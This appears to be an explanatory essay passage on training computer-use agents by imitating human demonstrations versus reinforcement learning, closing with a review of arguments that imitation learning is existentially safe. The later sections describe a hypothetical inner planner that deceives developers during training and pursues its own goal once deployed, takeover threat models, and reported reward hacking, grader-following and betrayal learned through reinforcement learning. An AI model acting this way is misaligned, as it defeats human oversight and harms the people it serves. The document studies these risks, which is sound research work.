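A preference of 56% corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points, and 68% to a lead of 0.75. The clone's single answers would then be 0.51 points behind the demonstrators', and raters would prefer the clone's answers about 37% of the time. The 37% is a rough estimate because it combines two separate comparisons.

Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13 points. If that rate continued, the clone would need about four doublings, or some 90,000 demonstrations, to match the people it copied. Nakano and colleagues would not expect the clone to surpass its demonstrators through imitation alone, unless it made fewer random mistakes than they did, as the chess networks did.

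Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less than selection. In 58% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting answers to the clone's, and combining reinforcement learning with selection did little better than selection alone. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less variety to select from. Selection also benefits from hindsight, since the reward model scores each answer after the clone has visited the pages.

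The gap between the clone and the reinforcement-learning model was much larger before the researchers tuned the clone's sampling temperature and the number of passes through the demonstrations. Comparing a method with a poorly tuned clone can therefore make that method look better than it is.

Making 64 attempts was harmless because WebGPT could only search and follow links, which isn't true of an agent that submits expense claims.

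### Closing a dialog box and booking a flight

*A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) tested cloning and reinforcement learning for agents that use a mouse and keyboard on MiniWoB++, a collection of 104 small web tasks, each scored by a program. In an earlier study with 17 hours of recorded demonstrations, clones had solved only 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random. Humphreys and colleagues paid 77 people to record about 6,300 hours, or 2.4 million demonstrations, and removed the roughly 5% that failed.

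Their network started without any pretraining. At every update it minimised the sum of a cloning loss and a reinforcement-learning loss, with equal weight on each. The combined agent matched the average human score across the collection, while agents trained with only one of the two losses did much worse. The average scores on individual tasks show where cloning alone fell short:

| Task | People | Cloning only | Cloning and reinforcement learning |
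|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Close a dialog box | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Pick a date, easiest version | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Pick a date, full version | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Delete a file with typed commands | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The clone could do tasks that take a click or two but failed at tasks that require a series of correct actions, as one would expect from compounding error.

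Booking a flight is also nearly impossible to learn by practice alone. The task has more than 1.9 billion possible variations, and an agent filling in the form at random almost never receives a reward. The demonstrations made success likely enough for reinforcement learning to work, even though the clone's score was 0.00, which is rounded and can still include an occasional success. Skills also carried over from easier tasks, since an agent trained on all 104 tasks together needed far less practice on each one than agents trained separately.

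With a thousandth of the recordings, or about six hours, the combined agent did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Its score rose steadily with more recordings, up to the full dataset. Humphreys and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so small differences between individual tasks may be due to chance. The agent's performance fell by 75% without a text description of the page's structure.

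### Matching a step and finishing a task

MiniWoB++ can score whole tasks because its pages are simulated. For real software, researchers often use a simpler method in which they show the agent each screen from a recording and check whether it chooses the recorded action. *UI-TARS* (2025), a technical report on a computer-use agent, calls this offline evaluation, and calls tests in which the agent operates the software itself online evaluation.

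Step accuracy is usually much higher than the share of tasks an agent can finish, partly because the agent never sees the results of its own mistakes in an offline test. However, counting a task as complete only if every step matches the recording understates success, because other valid routes and corrected mistakes count as failures. Sager and colleagues cite an agent that completed 12% of tasks under this rule but 36% on live websites. *UItron* (2025) tested the same models both ways on popular Chinese phone apps and found that they consistently did better online.

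Yang and colleagues measured step accuracy on a corrected set of Android recordings and task success on AndroidWorld, where agents operate real apps for up to 20 steps. Their own models are called GUI-Libra.

| Model | Steps matched | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 45.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3% | 27.0% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
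| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

Qwen3-VL-4B matched only about three percentage points more of the recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it completed more than three times as many live tasks. GUI-Libra-3B matched eight points more steps than Qwen3-VL-4B and completed slightly fewer tasks. If success required every action to match, an agent with GUI-Libra-8B's step accuracy would complete 11% of five-step tasks, far below the 42.6% it achieved on the live tasks. The recorded and live tasks differ, so step accuracy can't be converted exactly into a completion rate, but the size of this gap shows that a simple conversion would be misleading.

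The mismatch between matching recorded steps and completing tasks can be even larger. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compared six models. One matched 56.7% of recorded steps and completed 13% of AndroidWorld's tasks, while another matched 54.5% and completed 52%.

Part of the problem is that an ordinary offline test gives the model a history it did not produce. Qu and colleagues replace that history with the model's own reasoning and actions at every earlier step where it matched the recording. Scores from their test tracked success on AndroidWorld more closely than ordinary offline scores did. The test still can't measure recovery from mistakes, because it substitutes the recorded action whenever the model departs from it. Wang and colleagues' test accepts any of several actions at each step, and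 they found that task success with a limit of 15 steps followed a power law in step accuracy.

### Familiar and unfamiliar apps

If step accuracy rises predictably with the number of demonstrations, a developer can estimate how many it would take to make an agent reliable. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) made such an estimate with AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps that twenty annotators took a year to record.

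Each demonstration has an instruction for the whole task, such as setting an alarm for Saturday at 6 a.m., and one for each step, such as setting the hour to 6. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on different numbers of demonstrations and measured its step accuracy. They also left some apps out of the training data to test the model on apps it had not seen.

| Demonstrations | Whole-task instruction, familiar apps | Whole-task instruction, new apps | Step instruction, familiar apps | Step instruction, new apps |
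|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

With 100 demonstrations, whole-task accuracy was almost the same in new apps as in familiar ones. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in familiar apps but by less than 7 in new ones. The gap stayed smaller when the model received an instruction for each step, probably because pressing a named button is much the same in any app, but the right series of buttons depends on the app.

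Each tenfold increase in demonstrations raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. Li and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that an agent would need 2 million demonstrations to complete 95% of five-step tasks in familiar apps, and 150 million in new ones. That success rate requires 99% accuracy per step if steps succeed independently and the agent can't correct mistakes, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. At the $1.40 per task that OpenCUA's recordings cost, the demonstrations would cost $2.8 million for familiar apps and $210 million for new ones.

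These estimates are very uncertain. The larger one extends the trend to about 11,000 times as many demonstrations as the experiment used, and the trend can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Allowing for recovery would reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Yang and colleagues also report errors in action types or positions in roughly 20% of AndroidControl. A model approaching 99% accuracy on such labels would have to reproduce many of the annotators' mistakes.

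UI-TARS-7B, a later model trained on its developer's private data, made more progress on single steps than on planning. *ScaleTrack* (2025) lists its AndroidControl score as 90.8% with step instructions but 72.5% with whole-task instructions.

Qu and colleagues found a similar trend in HyperTrack, a collection of 16,080 demonstrations in 674 Chinese apps. They trained on sets of 16 to more than 13,000 demonstrations, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number. This held for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning also needed ever larger amounts of data to keep improving.

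### What practice needs from a clone

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur during training. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose the group has 16 attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that the group contains at least one success is:

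1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, so nearly all its practice is wasted. That share rises to 56% if cloning raises the model's success rate to 5%. Cloning can therefore greatly help reinforcement learning even when the clone is still too unreliable to use.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. If a clone completes 30% of the tasks but always does the same thing on a given task, each group of attempts consists entirely of successes or entirely of failures, and again there is nothing to learn. A clone with a lower success rate but more varied attempts could be a better starting point.

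Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, made this requirement precise. A policy π covers the demonstrator's policy π_D if there is some γ above zero such that, for every state s and action a:

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_D(a | s)

For example, if γ = 0.1, the clone takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does, so it could need up to ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action.

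Standard cloning can fail this test. Suppose the expense form occasionally freezes, and clerks then wait 90% of the time and refresh the page 10% of the time. If the form freezes in only five recordings, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that nobody refreshes in any of them. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies then gives refreshing a probability of zero. If waiting never works, the clone can practise forever without discovering the solution, even though the clerks knew it.

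Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, this happens at least half the time when there are too few demonstrations. In those tasks, no amount of practice starting from the clone can reach the demonstrator's performance.

Adding random actions everywhere would restore coverage, but it would also make the clone press random buttons on pages where the right action is clear. The proposed remedy adds variety only where the recordings leave doubt. Let n be the number of times the state appears in the recordings, n(a) the number of times the demonstrator took action a there, and K the number of possible actions. If every possible demonstrator is equally likely beforehand, averaging over those that could have made the recordings gives:

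π(a | s) = (n(a) + 1) / (n + K)

Suppose there are five recordings of the frozen form, the clerk waits in all of them, and four actions are possible. This policy then waits with probability 6/9 and takes each of the other actions with probability 1/9. With 500 such recordings, the probability of each other action would fall to 1/504, or about 0.2%. The method mixes a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone. If the share is a tenth and there are five recordings, the agent refreshes about once every 90 times it meets the frozen form. Before practice, the mixed policy has the same performance guarantee as the ordinary clone, up to a constant factor. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that its coverage is close to the best possible for a policy with that guarantee.

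Counting is impractical because real states rarely repeat exactly. The researchers therefore trained several models on random resamplings of the demonstrations and measured how much the models' predictions differed in each state. They then added noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that disagreement and trained the clone on the noisy demonstrations.

In one test of the method, a robot sampled several actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a separate model trained on 1,000 practice attempts. Starting from the new kind of clone raised success from 59.4% to 74.2% at lifting an object and from 44.8% to 52.4% at a harder assembly task. On a third task, success rose from 70.3% to 75.0%, but adding the same amount of noise everywhere did slightly better, at 77.9%.

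Nobody has yet shown the same gain for agents that operate software. A language model gives every action a nonzero probability, and its pretraining may already have taught it that people refresh frozen pages, but in practice it will almost never try an action with a probability of one in a million. Wagenmaker and colleagues also cite several studies of language models in which a lower loss before reinforcement learning did not predict better results afterwards, and sometimes predicted worse ones, because the models had become overconfident.

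### Using recordings as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning in live software is slow and expensive because each attempt needs its own running copy of the program. Qu and colleagues therefore compared fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that uses only recordings. The model is given a recorded screen and generates 16 responses. A response earns one point for the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, and another if the details match the recorded action. For a click, any position inside the recorded button counts as a match.

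Training with this reward produced higher step accuracy than fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations. The improvement was modest in familiar apps and considerably larger in unfamiliar ones. The overall result was the same with a second base model.

The agent still acted only on screens that the annotators had reached, so the comparison doesn't show what practice on whole tasks adds. The same recordings also supplied the correct actions for both methods. Reinforcement learning probably did better partly because its reward accepts any click on the correct button, whereas the fine-tuning loss favours the exact point the annotator clicked. The model also learned from 16 of its own responses for each screen, compared with a single written answer in fine-tuning, so the amount of training differed even though the number of demonstrations was the same.

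A reward based on matching still penalises valid actions that nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to its cloned policy even when the reward is misleading. They also reduce the punishment for a mismatch when few of the agent's responses match the recording. If seven out of eight responses choose "Travel", as the clerk did, the eighth is probably wrong. But if only one matches, the other seven may include good alternatives.

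Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 81,000 recorded steps, then applied this reinforcement learning to 40,000 of them. The smallest model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 3.5% to 25.2%, and the largest model's from 30.4% to 42.6%. On live websites, the largest model improved from 19.3% to 28.0%. These gains combine the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The agents never practised in running software, so agents can still learn useful behaviour from recordings when the training accounts for the recordings' ambiguity.

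### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

The better results in unfamiliar apps fit a popular slogan, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which is the title of a 2025 paper. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. The paper trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with the new rules, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning seemed to have memorised the old ones. The same difference appeared when the tasks looked different. But reinforcement learning worked only after some supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to write its answers in a consistent format.

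Critics have since argued that the experiment tested a poor form of fine-tuning. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the card game and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Lin traced much of the failure to using the same instruction template in every example. When the instruction never changes, a model can reach a low loss without using it, and will then ignore a new one. Varying the instructions largely solved this problem. Adding written reasoning helped the models with harder puzzles, and together the two changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

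*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a similar objection to a wider group of studies. The original experiment did not train on long written reasoning, and a later one trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from measuring whether it can apply new ones elsewhere. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that process images, but tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

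The most direct challenge came in November 2026, when Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually learns from many more attempts than fine-tuning. A model that makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems has 16,000 attempts to learn from, while a typical fine-tuning set might have one solution per problem. In their experiments with Qwen models, fine-tuning generalised much better when it was given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning. When the total number of attempts was matched, the two methods performed equally well. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when the solutions also came from a carefully chosen mixture of sources instead of a single larger model.

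These results are strong evidence that the fine-tuning loss itself does not cause memorisation. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions. But most of this evidence comes from puzzles and reasoning problems, where a model can produce thousands of varied solutions and a program can check them.

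Recordings of people tend to have the features that make fine-tuning generalise badly. AndroidControl's 15,283 demonstrations cover 14,548 tasks, so nearly every task has only one recording. Asking people to do each task in 16 ways would cost about 16 times as much, whereas extra attempts by a model add only the cost of computing. Reinforcement learning therefore has a practical advantage for interface agents, even if fine-tuning on equally plentiful and varied data would work just as well.

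### What developers say about their recipes

OpenAI describes splitting training in a similar way in its system card for Operator, the computer-use agent it released in January 2025. Supervised learning taught the model to read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events. The training data included demonstrations by people hired to carry out tasks on a computer, but OpenAI did not say how many there were or what share of the data they made up.

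According to the survey of fine-tuning for reasoning models, the mainstream view is that fine-tuning supplies basic behaviour and reinforcement learning refines it through exploration and feedback. The MiniWoB++ results support a version of this view, although the demonstrations there must have taught more than clicking, since an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone could hardly have learned to complete the flight form.

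Developers of open models use different training methods. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier systems for operating software or finding things on a screen, of which five use only fine-tuning, three use only reinforcement learning, and three use both. The training data for the last three (UI-TARS, GLM-4.1V and Ferret-UI Lite) is private, so outsiders can't test how much the human demonstrations contributed by retraining the systems without them.

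Developers sometimes withhold data to protect privacy. HyperTrack's developers removed names, faces, payment details and private conversations from their screenshots, and dropped recordings they couldn't clean without hiding important parts of the screen. They still released only a preview of the test set at first, while the rest went through a privacy and legal review.

The share of human demonstrations is also becoming harder to define. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a shift from recordings labelled by hand to a mixture of sources that programs can check. In one such system, EvoCUA, a model generates tasks along with programs that test the results, and training uses the attempts that pass. No person demonstrates these tasks, but if the model attempting them first learned to use a computer from human recordings, the data may still contain some of the demonstrators' habits.

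## Does imitating people make an agent safe?

An agent that practises for reward may learn to score well in ways its developers never wanted, such as reaching the confirmation page with the wrong country filled in. An agent that only copies clerks has no reason to look for such tricks. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to the worst case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

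This is a narrow kind of safety. An imitator could satisfy it and still lie to a customer or delete the wrong record.

### The argument in five premises

With its assumptions written out, the argument has five premises:

1. People chose the actions in the training data.
2. Training adjusts the agent only to predict those actions, regardless of what the actions bring about.
3. The agent predicts so well that its behaviour is hard to tell from a person's, even in new situations.
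4. No process inside the agent pursues a goal of its own and takes over the output.
5. People don't take total control of humanity, and hardly anyone who did would accept human extinction.

An agent that took over the world and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, so a good imitator won't do this if the premises hold.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the training, so a developer can check them. The other three are harder to establish. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has questioned whether imitators can copy people closely enough for premise 3. Cohen and Hutter answer arguments from Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. These arguments are mostly about premise 4. Premise 5 is open to dispute because people have never had the powers that an advanced agent might have.

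### Could a goal arise inside the imitator?

People make plans, so a model that predicts them well may contain something that plans. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how a planner inside a neural network might deceive its developers. They claimed only that this could happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation, where it has four steps:

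1. Training produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal.
2. The planner works out that it is part of a program on a computer, that training changes the program, and that people will later put it to use.
3. During training, it outputs accurate predictions so that training leaves it unchanged.
4. Once in use, it outputs whatever serves its goal, which may include gaining control over people.

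Cohen and Hutter reply to step 1 that predicting people requires only the kind of planning people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, not the kind that would seize every available resource to make sure of success. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, a routine that predicts which emails someone would send to order computers doesn't send them. This second point is weaker for an agent, because the surrounding program carries out whatever the network outputs.

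They reply to step 2 that training does not reward the planner for modelling its effect on the world. While the network is computing a prediction, the planner's choices change only the rest of that computation. A planner that ignores everything after the computation can predict just as well as one that also models the computer and its future users, and it is simpler, so training should favour it. The same reply applies to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a process directing the model's attention could predict better if it controlled more of the world's resources. But the reply may be weaker for computer-use agents, because their recordings show clicks changing pages and their pretraining text describes how developers train models.

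Cohen and Hutter argue that step 3 fails because the planner couldn't protect itself from changes made during training. To pass training, the network needs a part that predicts people accurately, and the planner has only the trivial job of approving that part's predictions. Each update changes the parameters to improve prediction, so training would gradually repurpose the planner's parameters for prediction. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve a prediction or make it worse. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, since the planner and the predictor could share parameters in some architectures.

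Step 4 fails if any of the first three steps fails. The replies make disaster by this route look unlikely, but they rest on reasoning about what training favours, and no experiment has confirmed them for very capable imitators.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes a simpler way for premise 4 to fail. A clone might learn the demonstrator's planning slightly wrong, for example by leaving out the limit on how far ahead the person looks. Cohen and Hutter answer that an agent clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from perfect ones, and that a model has to fit all of its data, including the cases where people did not act optimally. This answer depends on the data, because a planner that looks one day ahead and a planner with no limit would make the same clicks in a 20-second recording of an expense claim. Krueger was also unsure how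 much the problem matters, because small errors in the copied planning might be harmless.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting people can take more intelligence than being a person. Suppose a web page lists 15,347 followed by its prime factors, 103 and 149. The author could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise the number to predict them. Training therefore continues to reward ability beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if the resulting model thought the way people do. Some reviewers agreed about ability but objected that this doesn't settle how the model thinks. A more capable predictor can still output what a clerk would do. The argument makes premise 4 more important, because if a goal did take over, the model would be more capable of pursuing it.

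Cohen and Hutter also address two exotic worries. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere were generating its data and would plant harmful "mistakes" in it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler. Branwen imagined a model that continues its own text as though it were a story about an AI taking over the world. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work, so an imitator of that author wouldn't either. The model could still do lesser harm in such a role, as research on emergent misalignment suggests.

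### When the copy is imperfect

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking over the blocks every time.

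The cloning loss has the same flaw. The robot can't stack the blocks quickly, so the teacher wants it to stack them slowly. But the teacher never stacks them slowly, so assigning probability to slow stacking doesn't reduce the loss. The only recorded behaviour the robot can reproduce is the failure.

An agent may far surpass people at some things and be unable to match them at others, so we can't assume that an imitator will be either too incompetent to take over the world or accurate enough to be safe. The behaviour of such an agent depends on how it makes up for what it can't copy. Distribution shift adds to the problem by leaving the clone without human examples to follow. Christiano suggests having the robot fall back on maximising something, such as a person's rating of its actions, but that gives up premise 2.

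Another remedy keeps the imitation and lets the agent ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose an expense form freezes and two models of the clerk remain plausible:

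| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refresh the page | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Delete the claim | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | 0.3 |

If the true clerk is among the models, the imitator never takes an action more often than the clerk would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a bound on how likely an event is when the imitator acts, if that event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts. They also prove that requests for help quickly become rarer. However, nobody can run the exact method on a realistic problem, and there is no good approximation for large models yet.

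### People deceive and seek power

Even a perfect copy of a person may not be safe. People lie and steal, and many want power. No one has ever had the means to take control of all humanity, so we can learn little from history about who would do it if they could. A clone that works a thousand times faster than a person, or runs in a million copies, may face choices that no demonstrator has faced. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises this concern about people in extreme circumstances, and therefore about imitations of them.

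The best reply is that premise 5 can hold even if people aren't good. It requires only that hardly anyone would accept extinction, which would kill their own family and friends. This is plausible, but it offers no protection against tyranny. One could also reply that imitators would never become powerful enough to take over, but then they would be safe because they are weak, not because they resemble people.

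Developers can reduce the risk by choosing trustworthy demonstrators. Sampling at a low temperature also helps, because it suppresses rare misconduct just as it suppresses the chess players' scattered blunders. It does not help in situations the model can recognise where most demonstrators are dishonest.

### Is pure imitation too weak?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation alone can't produce an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge. He expects developers who want such an AI to turn to systems that choose actions for their results, and he expects those systems to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

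In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes supports the claim about weakness with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra from a model's training data, then gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks. A person could master the subject over several weeks because their brain changes as they learn. The model's parameters stay fixed, and it has a limited number of processing steps for each token, so Byrnes predicts that it would never understand the books well enough to build on them.

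Critics reply that the model could write explanations for itself and use them in later steps, much as people use notes. Byrnes answers that the notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment. Another critic argues that people do invent new fields, so a model that can't is a poor imitator, and the fault would be in the model rather than in imitation itself. The achievements of today's leading models don't settle this because those models also trained on reward.

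This objection leaves the safety argument intact but makes it less useful. If agents trained on reward are more capable, developers have a commercial reason to build them. At least for operating software, adding reinforcement learning to cloning has already produced much better agents.

### Three agents

The argument applies differently to agents with different training, even if they all begin by copying demonstrations.

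| Premise | Cloned from people | Cloned from another model | Cloned from people, then trained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People chose the actions | Yes | No | Only in the first stage |
| 2. Training only predicts actions | Yes | Yes, unless results decide which attempts to copy | No |
| 3. The agent behaves like a person | If the copy is good enough | Only if the teacher does too | Reward can lead it away |
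| 4. No inner goal takes over | Disputed | Disputed, and the teacher may have one to copy | More doubtful, since training favours whatever earns reward |
| 5. People wouldn't cause extinction | Probably true | Says nothing about the teacher | Doesn't cover what reward has taught |

Cohen and Hutter defend the safety of agents cloned from people, but few current agents learn only from people. OpenCUA's models, for example, learned their clicks mainly from people and their written reasoning from Claude.

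An agent cloned from another model is only as safe as its teacher. If the teacher learned to exploit loopholes for reward, the student may copy that habit from its trajectories. Supervised training can instil such a disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used it to make three versions of an open model, each trained to satisfy a different party: the user, OpenAI's leadership or the grader that scores the model's work. On short programming tasks, each version then favoured the party it had been trained to satisfy. The study didn't test whether a student picks up such a disposition from a teacher's ordinary work.

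Keeping only the teacher's successful attempts also weakens premise 2, because results then influence what the student learns. Filtering recordings of people this way does less damage, because a person still took every remaining action.

The agent trained on reward falls outside the argument, because its training no longer aims only at prediction. Developers often try to keep such an agent close to the clone by penalising the divergence between the two policies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may not keep it close to people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that no person would take, so it gives them a small probability. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common. If the agent restricts itself to behaviour that the clone would show with probability p, the divergence is:

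KL(agent‖clone) = log(1/p)

A limit of 10 on the divergence therefore allows any behaviour that the clone would show at least once in about 22,000 attempts. The limit covers the whole conversation, so once the agent has switched to the unusual behaviour, continuing it adds little to the divergence.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with the language model Mixtral playing both a teacher and a student. The agent controlled the teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with silence, which let the agent collect many half-rewards in one conversation. With a limit of 10, it did this only some of the time. A separate model compared the transcripts and rated the original teacher above the agent 89% of the time at the higher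 limit and 85% at the lower one. The agent stayed within its limit while behaving as almost no human teacher would, although silence is far from catastrophic and the theory concerns an idealised predictor.

In theory, penalising an agent for diverging from the imitator that asks for help would solve this problem. That imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent that stays close to it stays at least as close to the demonstrator.

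Other experiments measure how training on reward changes a model's aims. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Comparing the two copies' behaviour showed whose preferences the model followed, and later versions increasingly followed the grader's. In tests of honesty, whether the late version kept a promise depended heavily on which behaviour it expected the grader to reward.

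Training on reward can also change behaviour outside the task. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*) rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent and also became more selfish in other tests. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to.

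Not every agent trained on reward is an extinction risk. Cohen and Hutter worry about highly competent agents that plan over the long term, and they want regulators to restrict those without burdening pure imitators. An agent trained on reward to complete five-step web forms is neither a long-term planner nor a pure imitator, so its developer needs evidence about how that agent behaves, even if its first demonstrations all came from careful clerks.
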